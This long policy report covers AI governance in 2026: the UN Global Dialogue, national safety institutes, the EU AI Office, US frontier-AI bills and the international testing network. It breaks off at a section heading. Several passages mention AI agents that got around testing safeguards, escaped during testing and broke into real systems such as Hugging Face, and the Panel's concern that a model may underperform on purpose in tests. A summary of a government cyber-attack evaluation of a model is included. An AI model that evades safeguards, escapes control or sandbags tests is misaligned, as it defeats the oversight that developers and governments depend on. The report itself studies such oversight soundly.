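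The submissions came from whoever chose to write, so they are not a representative sample, but the governments' ranking is plausible. Most UN members are developing countries with no frontier developer, and many of their officials worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it. The two priorities also partly overlap, because a government needs technical staff to test a model or judge a company's claims about it. But capacity-building also includes programmes such as training doctors to use AI, which do little about loss of control.

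The published attendance figures differ. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript, records one of the Co-Chairs telling the closing session that more than 4,200 people from 1,800 organisations and nearly 170 states had registered. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, 163 national delegations, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. The most likely explanation is that some people registered but did not attend. By the lower count, about 30 of the UN's 193 members sent no delegation.

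*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) warned in January against spending the Dialogue's two days on scripted national statements, but these filled much of the last afternoon. Russia's deputy minister for digital development praised two Russian language models and complained that chip makers, cloud providers and model developers restrict access. Chile's science minister asked for common standards and urged governments to act on their intentions. Romania's delegate welcomed talks between the leading AI powers and called for restraint where the stakes are highest. The prepared statements continued until the session overran and the organisers had to clear the room.

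Statements like these do little to build the trust that an assurance game requires, because a government can publicly promise caution whatever it plans to do at home. The thematic sessions may have been more useful. One Co-Chair told the closing session that delegations in the thematic sessions had turned to implementation, such as legal frameworks and teacher training, and that there was "a gap of practical mechanisms", not of principles. The Co-Chairs had an interest in presenting the meeting as a success, but this is a fairly candid description of what it lacked.

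### The split over human rights

*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, compares the national statements. It finds no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the large bloc of developing countries. The statements of Türkiye, Japan and a group of countries that promotes AI capacity-building also did not mention human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based their approach on international human rights law.

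Uruguay's delegation invoked human rights when speaking for Uruguay but left them out when delivering the statement of the Group of 77 (2026). That looks more like the effect of drafting for a very large group than like hostility to human rights, at least on Uruguay's part. Japan's omission is also a reason not to read the list as a division between democracies and authoritarian states. A missing phrase is weak evidence of what a government believes, though it does show how that government chose to use its few minutes of speaking time.

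The scholars found just as little agreement on where governments should deal with AI risks to peace or security. They thought universal access to AI technology, and the ability to govern it, was the one common theme on which the Dialogue might deliver commitments. This fits the governments' ranking in the written submissions, but is rather discouraging for anyone who hoped the Dialogue would focus on frontier risk.

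### What the Co-Chairs could agree to write

The first Co-Chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, released their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026, two months after Geneva. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office, lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
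- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation have to continue.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, need consideration throughout the life of an AI system.
- AI is too big a subject for any one country, company or organisation to govern, so they need to cooperate, and the UN gives them a place to do it.

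It is hard to imagine a government objecting to any of these. The third point also hides the split in the national statements, because a government can agree to "consider" human rights without accepting any particular right or duty. None of the four deals with testing before release, loss of control or a level of capability at which development should stop. According to the closing remarks, delegates discussed a minimum safety baseline and common technical standards on the second morning, but the list of convergences includes neither.

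The Co-Chairs also recorded that governments still differ over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). This means governments have not agreed which systems to govern, which risks to address first or which body should be responsible.

Child protection was the most concrete of the recurring themes. Governments can picture the harm, and few fear that protecting children from it will make them lose a strategic race.

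### From Geneva to the 2027 review

The remaining steps are as follows.

| Date | Step | What can come of it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2026 | The President of the General Assembly appoints the new Co-Chairs | Consultations can begin |
| 15 December 2026 | Informal General Assembly meeting on responsible AI | Discussion only |
| 3–4 May 2027 | Second Dialogue, in New York, with the Panel's next annual report | A second Co-Chairs' summary |
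| By September 2027 | The Co-Chairs consult governments | "Common understandings", if governments agree |
| September 2027 | Review of the Global Digital Compact | The Assembly can take up the common understandings, and may also reconsider the Dialogue's future |

The new Co-Chairs are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They have 199 days from their appointment to the opening in New York. Tammsaar and López said in Geneva that their teams worked for 249 days on the first session, which did not have to produce an agreed text. The resolution does not require the consultations to finish before the May meeting, so the Co-Chairs could use the summer as well.

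The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, recommends that they use the Panel's findings to guide the consultations. This is sensible but will be hard to do, because the Panel presents its next annual report at the Dialogue itself. Diplomats who negotiate before May will mostly have to rely on the preliminary report of July 2026 and any thematic briefs published since. Holding the main negotiations after May would give them newer evidence but less than four months to use it.

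López and Tammsaar left their successors a good standard by taking up a challenge from the Geneva discussions to arrive in 2027 with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments" instead of restated principles. The resolution does not require any government to bring such commitments.

### What governments proposed in September 2026

Two weeks after the summary came out, presidents and ministers arrived in New York for the General Assembly's annual speeches. Many wanted something stronger than a dialogue, and their proposals differ most in how binding they could be.

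| Proposer | Proposal | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General | A framework for assessing AI risks | None by itself; governments could choose to use it |
| United Kingdom | Global principles | None, unless governments turn them into law |
| Türkiye | A UN convention | Binding on the states that join |
| Singapore | A framework convention | Binding on the states that join, with general duties first and detailed rules later |
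| Germany and Singapore | Mandatory testing and incident reporting | Depends on national laws or a treaty |
| Finland and Norway, with other leaders | A declaration asking states to explore a new institution | None |

A framework convention is easier to start than a complete treaty because governments can join before they have settled the hardest details. But they may accept the general duties and never agree on the rest. Principles are easier still to agree on, but a government that breaks them faces criticism at most. Austria proposed an instrument on autonomous weapons, which the Dialogue could not take up because its mandate excludes military AI.

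Support for these proposals overlaps. The German and Singaporean leaders and the Turkish foreign minister also signed the Finnish and Norwegian declaration, so a government can support a modest political statement now and a treaty in the long run. The Secretary-General's framework needs experts to write it and governments to use it, while a convention needs negotiators with a mandate and then ratification by the states that matter. At most, the Dialogue could help by naming one of these ideas a "priority area" in its common understandings.

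### What the Finnish and Norwegian declaration asks for

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. Its signatories also want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They want UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when an AI system crosses a capability threshold.

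The last function is the most original, since it would give governments an agreed moment to meet instead of leaving them to react to each scandal. But the signatories did not specify the thresholds or who would decide whether a model had crossed one. As long as companies set their own thresholds and run most of their own tests, an institution could learn late, or never learn, that a model had crossed one.

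The first request also has a gap, because it is addressed to companies and only governments can make testing mandatory. The signatories also cite AI systems that got around testing safeguards and broke into real systems, but the 2026 incidents happened during training and testing, before deployment. A rule that only requires tests before release would not have prevented them, though better testing protocols might have.

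In the declaration, political leaders asked states to explore an institution. As the Hindustan Times pointed out, it neither creates a UN agency nor sets up a compulsory testing regime. It began on 21 September with 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission, and the number of countries behind it has since passed 30. People who describe a call by more than 30 political leaders for an AI agency very probably mean this declaration, but that description is too strong.

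The vagueness was partly deliberate. Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president and one of the two organisers, told Politico that he would personally prefer something like the IAEA within the UN, according to enikos.gr's *AI*, a Greek report of the interview. But he wanted to leave the choice open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it involved the UN. The other organiser, the Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre, pointed instead to the G7 and Britain's coming G20 presidency, saying he would be encouraged to see them take up the task.

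They put the coalition together quickly, which a group of willing leaders can do because it does not have to persuade the unwilling. Citing the Wall Street Journal, reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες* reports Støre's recollection that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, replied to his message within ten minutes to say that Canada was in. Carney had his own idea for a global body for "technological stability" that would help set rules and limits.

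The US government, the most important one, is among the unwilling. President Trump told the Assembly that the United States would reject any globalist plan to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wanted governments to build their own expertise and to limit international cooperation to sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). China's ambassador asked for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms, and the French foreign minister wanted an international framework, but neither country was among the first signatories. Britain was not among them either, although its foreign secretary promised to put AI at the centre of the G20 presidency.

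Kratsios's position is closer to the Dialogue's mandate than it sounds. Paragraph 4 provides for sharing best practices, and the United States let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote, but it objects to what the Dialogue might become. This objection predates the Dialogue's launch event in September 2025. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, records that the United States came out against all multilateral AI governance the day before the event.

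### Is a seat for everyone worth the bland text?

Very broad forums may settle for weak agreements because a sentence that needs everyone's consent is harder to pass when more governments take part. If each government had a 1% chance of blocking a given sentence, independently of the others, the sentence would have a 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, chance of surviving among 20 governments. Among 193 governments, the chance would fall to 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14%. The actual odds will differ because governments object in blocs and trade one sentence for another, but consensus is still much harder to reach in the larger group.

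The four convergences seem to confirm the criticism, but Geneva did not properly test it, because no government could veto the Co-Chairs' summary. López and Tammsaar could have described the dispute over institutions in full detail. Any blandness was their own choice, probably made to keep every government in the process. The first real test will be the 2027 consultations, when governments themselves have to accept the wording.

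The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes the Geneva meeting as the first dedicated to AI governance that gathered all UN members. Guterres defended the Dialogue there by saying it "gives every country a seat at the table". That slightly overstates what is new, because every UN member already has a seat in the General Assembly, which has passed resolutions on AI. Companies and researchers also take part in the Dialogue, which they cannot do as equals in the Assembly.

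A dedicated meeting matters to countries that the G7 and most other AI forums leave out. A delegate from one small state said in Geneva that their country had come so as not to be a footnote, a remark López repeated in her closing speech. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) calls the Dialogue a rare opportunity while other routes to cooperation are shrinking. China asked for more at the 2025 launch, where its vice foreign minister called for "equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits", according to *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). The Dialogue offers equal participation, but it cannot offer equal decision-making because it makes almost no decisions.

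A dialogue open to all governments could still produce more than a bland text if they struck a bargain. Developing countries want computing power, skills and access to models, while the declaration's signatories want testing and incident reports. Each side could support the other's request, and the declaration already takes a step toward this by promising every region access to expertise and evaluation. But American companies and agencies hold much of what developing countries want, and the US government has shown no interest in trading it for rules it opposes. A smaller deal looks more realistic, with richer signatories paying for evaluation training and the recipients agreeing to report incidents.

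A good test of the 2027 common understandings will be whether they include any commitment that a government could be shown to have broken. A promise to tell other governments about a serious AI incident within a fixed number of days would meet this test, and leaders from 20 countries have already asked for shared reporting of that kind. "Human rights must be considered" would fail, because no inspector or journalist could show that a government had broken it.

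## How do national AI safety institutes differ from the UN bodies?

National AI safety institutes can examine frontier models, but the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue cannot. An institute's staff give a model difficult tasks, sometimes before its release, and record what it can do. Each institute belongs to one government and serves it first. The British and American institutes can examine unreleased models only with the developers' permission, and neither can order a company to hold a model back. The European Union, however, has given its regulator, the EU AI Office, legal powers over the companies.

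### From access to report

The kind of access testers have to a model affects what they can learn about it. The public version of a chatbot will usually refuse to help with a cyberattack, so testing it may reveal more about its refusals than its abilities. Developers may therefore hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards under agreements that the US institute signed in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The agreements cover tests before and after release.

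The testers then pick a harm, work out what abilities someone would need to cause it, and build tasks that require those abilities. This is fairly simple for cyberattacks, because testers can build a practice network and let the model attack it. Testers can't ask a model to make a real pathogen, so biological tests use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory procedures, and a good score on those is weaker evidence of real danger.

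Testers run each task several times, since a model may succeed once and fail the next time. They also decide which tools the model gets and how long it may work. A low score can mean that the model is weak, that it ran out of time, or that it underperformed on purpose, a possibility the UN Panel recognizes. High scores can also mislead. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that testers of a flight-booking agent, for example, used to check only whether it had booked the right flight, and so could miss a serious mistake along the way (La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*).

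An institute may share its results with three groups. The developer gets the details and can fix problems before release. Ministers and security agencies get findings that are too sensitive to publish. The public gets a summary if the institute releases one. None of these groups has to act on the findings, because the British and American institutes advise but do not issue licences.

### The British institute

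The British government launched its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The renamed institute put more emphasis on crime and national security, and ministers said it would not deal with freedom of speech. It had already been testing models for cyber and biological risks, so its technical work changed less than the new name suggests.

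The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no Act of Parliament sets out its powers. A minister could therefore reorganise or close it without new legislation, and a company that refuses it access breaks no law. In 2025 the government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but these are statements of intent that no court would enforce.

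The British institute's strengths are its money, staff and testing record. The Associated Press puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million for the British institute. It had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. It has also run the same kinds of cyber test since 2023, according to *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. It can therefore compare a new model with its predecessors on equal terms, which a company that tests only its own models cannot easily do.

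### The American centre

The American counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The executive branch set it up alone, and Congress has not formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

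The centre's mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. The centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of control, the subject of the UN Panel's first brief, is not among the examples. The centre also assesses the AI systems of America's adversaries, including possible backdoors.

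The centre also represents American interests abroad, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. No UN body would be given such a task. The centre's evaluators may be fair, but a foreign government has good reason to ask whether an agency with this task would publicise a finding that strengthened the case for foreign regulation.

Even so, the centre has gained access to more companies. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described them as the first of their kind. The centre later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, which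 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says provide for evaluation before deployment.

While its access grew, the centre became less stable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

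### Japan, Singapore, South Korea, India and China

Other governments have mostly built their institutes out of existing organisations. Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and much of the institute's work is writing guides that help companies test their own systems. Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. South Korea placed its institute in a state electronics laboratory in November 2024. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for the institute, which gives it a firmer legal footing than the British or American one.

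India announced its institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other partners with a small central hub. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, dates from February 2025 and is also a network, made up of existing universities and laboratories. It represents Chinese researchers at international meetings, but outsiders know little about whether it tests unreleased Chinese models. That matters because China is the only one of these five countries with several developers close to the frontier. The other four depend largely on foreign companies for the most capable models, so their own institutes give them expertise but don't guarantee access to those models.

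### What three successes in ten attempts mean

Anthropic gave Britain's AI Security Institute early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company announced on 7 April 2026, and the institute tested how well it could attack computer networks. The evaluation shows what a good institute can and cannot find out. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test.

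The first was a set of "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. However, each challenge tests one skill at a time, and a real attacker has to combine many skills without getting stuck.

The second kind of test used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking complete control of it, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. The testers told the model to attack, gave it access to the network, and let it use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) in each attempt. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done even once.

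Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps across its ten attempts, or about 220 in total. The three complete attacks account for 96 of those, which leaves about 124 for the seven failed attempts, or roughly 18 steps each. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps over all its attempts. So Mythos Preview's failed attempts got about as far as a typical attempt by its predecessor, and its main advance was that it sometimes completed the attack.

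Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If the attempts were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 is about 7% to 65%. Even a low rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. At 30% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

That last calculation assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker. On a well-defended company's network, the first failure might alert the security team and cause the next four attempts to fail too. The simulated network had no defenders and lacked defensive tools that companies often have, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. It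 could not say whether the model would succeed against strong defences.

The test may also understate the model's ability. Performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so an attacker with a larger budget might do better. The model also failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which imitates a network with industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so we can infer little from the failure about its skill with industrial machinery.

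Neither test shows whether the model would attack anyone on its own initiative, because the testers instructed it to attack. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face raise that question, and answering it requires a test in which nobody asks for an attack and the testers watch whether one happens.

The institute could use the result to warn Anthropic and the British government, but it had no power to delay the model. It also published advice for organisations everywhere to install security updates, control who has access to what, and keep thorough logs. It planned harder simulations with active defenders, because tests on undefended networks will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

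The AI Security Institute also kept testing, and reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 out of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 out of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 out of 10. With so few attempts, Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 could partly be luck, but a first success on the second network makes a real improvement more likely. Because the model kept its name while its abilities changed, a regulator that approved "Mythos Preview" in April based on the first test would have approved a weaker model than the later version.

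### A regulator in Brussels

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and applies the AI Act, a binding law. Developers of general-purpose models that fall under the Act must have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. They must also prepare technical documentation, though some open-source models are exempt from parts of this duty. Developers whose models could cause large-scale harm have further duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. They must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft or attack. Open-source models in this riskier group are not exempt from any of these duties, including documentation.

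These obligations began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It now has a ladder of powers:

- It can require a developer to hand over documents and other information, under Article 91 of the Act.
- If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.
- It can require a developer to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
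- It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The 3% is the larger figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company that turns over €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can evaluate models before their release, which the British and American institutes can do only by agreement.

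So far the Commission has used only its mildest enforcement power, the formal request for information. It sent the first requests in late August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

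News reports have often merged the Commission's copyright inquiry with its safety questions to AI companies. For example, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* mentions more than 30 companies in a story about AI models that attacked other firms. According to Mondaq, that number refers to the copyright inquiry, and the Commission has not said how many companies received the safety questions. OpenAI and Anthropic received them, and according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office wrote to the two companies after judging the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient.

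This is already more than a voluntary institute can do, since a developer that gives the Commission misleading answers risks a fine. But a request doesn't mean the Commission has found that anyone broke the law. It was still reviewing replies in October, and by early December no public report showed that it had fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers. The Commission also has to catch up technically. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that it is building its own secure test environments, in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI. Until these work, the Commission will depend heavily on what companies and outside evaluators tell it, so a large fine may deter less than it seems to.

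Its legal reach is also uncertain. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Legal experts disagree about whether they cover the summer's incidents, which happened during testing. If they do not, Europe's strongest powers begin only after testing, the stage at which the agents escaped. A developer could also keep a model out of Europe, but it would lose a very large market.

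### The American bill to halt dangerous models

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would give the US Commerce Department a similar power to stop a model. It began as part of the "Great American AI Act", a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. They then split the draft into separate bills. The FRONTIER Act contains the safety provisions, and Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with five co-sponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It is still far from becoming law.

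WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. Because the power covers development as well as release, it could apply to dangerous activity inside a laboratory, where it is unclear whether the European rules apply.

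Private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would carry out the routine checks. The heaviest duties would apply only to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, according to amuse on X's commentary *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, which also raises concerns about a shortage of licensed assessors. These assessors would have to judge whether a company's safety plan kept catastrophic risk acceptably low, including when the company used the model internally. A company could challenge an emergency order within the administration, but the courts would have only limited power to review the order.

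Anthropic, which would itself be subject to the law, has circulated a rival draft that would make a halt much harder. The government could block a model only if it threatened imminent harm of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, caused by a cyberattack, a biological weapon or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to order the suspension, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* explains. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from a government that wants to punish a critic or favour a competitor, but agents can do a lot of damage while lawyers prepare a case. A short emergency order, which would lapse unless a judge confirmed it, would largely address both concerns.

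Other legislators want the government to do the testing. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a Department of Energy programme that developers would have to join before deploying models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that developers would also have to hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. This would give American testers the legal access they now lack.

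*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would let states keep stricter laws and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, so she will probably have to reintroduce it.

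The Democrats will control both houses from January, which improves her chances of a vote. But President Trump could veto the bill, and an override takes two thirds of each house, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. The Democrats have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Unless Republicans support the bill or the president changes his mind, it is unlikely to become law before 2029.

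The US government already has a blunter tool in export controls, which led Anthropic to switch off two of its models in June 2026, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* These controls are separate from the testing centre and exist to control who gets a technology, so they are poorly suited to a model that is dangerous within the US.

### Four bodies compared

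| | UN Panel | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | General Assembly resolution | Part of a ministry, with no statute of its own | Part of the Commerce Department, without authorisation from Congress | AI Act, a binding EU law |
| Access to models | No right of access; does no testing | Voluntary, sometimes before release | Voluntary agreements with five companies, before and after release | Legal power to demand information and evaluate models |
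| Output | Annual reports and thematic briefs | Test results and advice, some of them public | Test results and guidelines; stopped publishing its safety reports in 2026 | Requests for information so far; also evaluations, orders and fines |
| Independence | No government approves its text, but it relies on donors | Answers to ministers | Answers to the Commerce Department and, informally, the White House | Part of the European Commission |
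| Power to stop a release | None | None | None | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |

The Panel has the most freedom to write what it thinks but the least evidence to work from. The two institutes can learn a great deal about a model, but they depend on a company for access and on a government for permission to speak publicly about what they find.

### Do the companies control the tests?

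Critics of voluntary access point out that a company can decide whether an institute sees a model, which version it sees and for how long. A developer can therefore refuse access if it has something to hide, or give testers less time than they need. An institute also has a reason to soften its findings, since it might lose access to the next model if it publishes a harsh report. There is no public case of an institute softening findings for this reason, though outsiders would find it hard to detect.

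The Mythos Preview report is only partial evidence of the British institute's independence. The institute published a worrying result about a company it depends on, and Anthropic evidently tolerated this. But a finding that a model is very good at hacking is also advertising for its capabilities. Virkkunen has suggested that companies' own warnings about their systems may be part of their marketing. A report that a company's safeguards were poor or that its published safety claims were wrong would be a better test of the institute's independence.

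Companies have reasons to cooperate. Government testers can draw on secret intelligence about real attackers, which no company has, and their approval carries more weight than a company's own. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give the US centre more money and support. The June export order also gives American developers a reason to stay on good terms with officials who can cut off their foreign customers, so access may be less voluntary in practice than it is in law, at least in the United States.

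National institutes do not need the developer's permission or help to test a model that anyone can download. The US centre has assessed one such model, the Chinese GLM-5.2. Institutes depend most on developers when testing closed models before release, and these include the most capable models.

Companies may also choose their own testers. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that leading developers signed an accord at the White House promising to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights organisation, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies can hire their own evaluators. One good answer is that a company can dismiss an auditor it pays, but it cannot dismiss a government institute or control its budget. The most it can do is refuse the institute access, which a government can prevent only by legislating.

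The criticism is therefore largely right about what voluntary institutes can guarantee. They are good at finding out what a cooperative company's model can do, but they offer little protection against a company that stops cooperating, which is the kind a government would most want to inspect.

### Can governments redirect the testers?

The American record strongly supports this second criticism. In about two years the centre has had three names, renegotiated its agreements to suit a new president and been given the task of opposing foreign regulation. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November two former officials told the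 Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

The White House said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI. Supporters add that this could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because a tiny agency without a permanent head has little influence to lose. A testing body also has to reach the people who can act on its findings, and elected governments are entitled to set their agencies' priorities.

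At the same time, the centre has become less open. Besides the unpublished reports, there is a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which the administration finalised in August and had not released when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Without seeing the tests or the results, people outside the government cannot tell whether officials have softened them to please the industry, though there is no public proof that they have.

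Britain's renaming of its institute was milder. The institute still publishes detailed results with their limitations, as in its Mythos Preview report. But no statute requires it to, so a future minister could end the practice.

A law would help both institutes, though it would not make them independent. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have established the US centre in law and authorised $100 million a year for it, ten times its present allocation. Congress could still cut the money, and a president would still choose the people in charge. A requirement to publish a summary of every evaluation within, say, 90 days, with only the dangerous details removed, would be harder to evade. The summaries would also help countries that have no institute and give the UN Panel evidence it cannot gather itself.

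## Do smaller groups of countries achieve more than a universal body?

Small groups of countries have done more joint technical work than the UN bodies, mostly on how to test AI models, but they have not taken on stronger obligations. The clearest example of this technical work is a network of ten members whose testing institutes have run three joint exercises since 2024. There is no public sign that any of them changed a company's model release or a government's rules.

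### A network without powers

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Germany and Italy were among the signatories of its founding statement of intent, but neither is a member in its own right. Kenya was the last member added when the American government confirmed the membership in September, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India have similar institutes but are not members.

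The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, chaired by the United States. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists the Network's three concerns as synthetic content (such as faked images and voices), the testing of general-purpose models, and risk assessment. Just before the meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, urged members to agree on some safety practices, above all on the safety frameworks that companies had promised to write. Members have instead worked mostly on testing methods, which are less contentious.

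In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. That is probably not the whole explanation, since Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier that year. The Network's work changed little, because it had concentrated on measurement from the start.

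The members can agree on methods and publish advice, but they cannot demand a model from a company, bind each other or block a release. They completed their first best-practice guidance in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for outside evaluators, who face no penalty for ignoring it, and covers how to choose a test, keep results comparable, get the best performance out of a model and keep proper logs.

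### The joint tests

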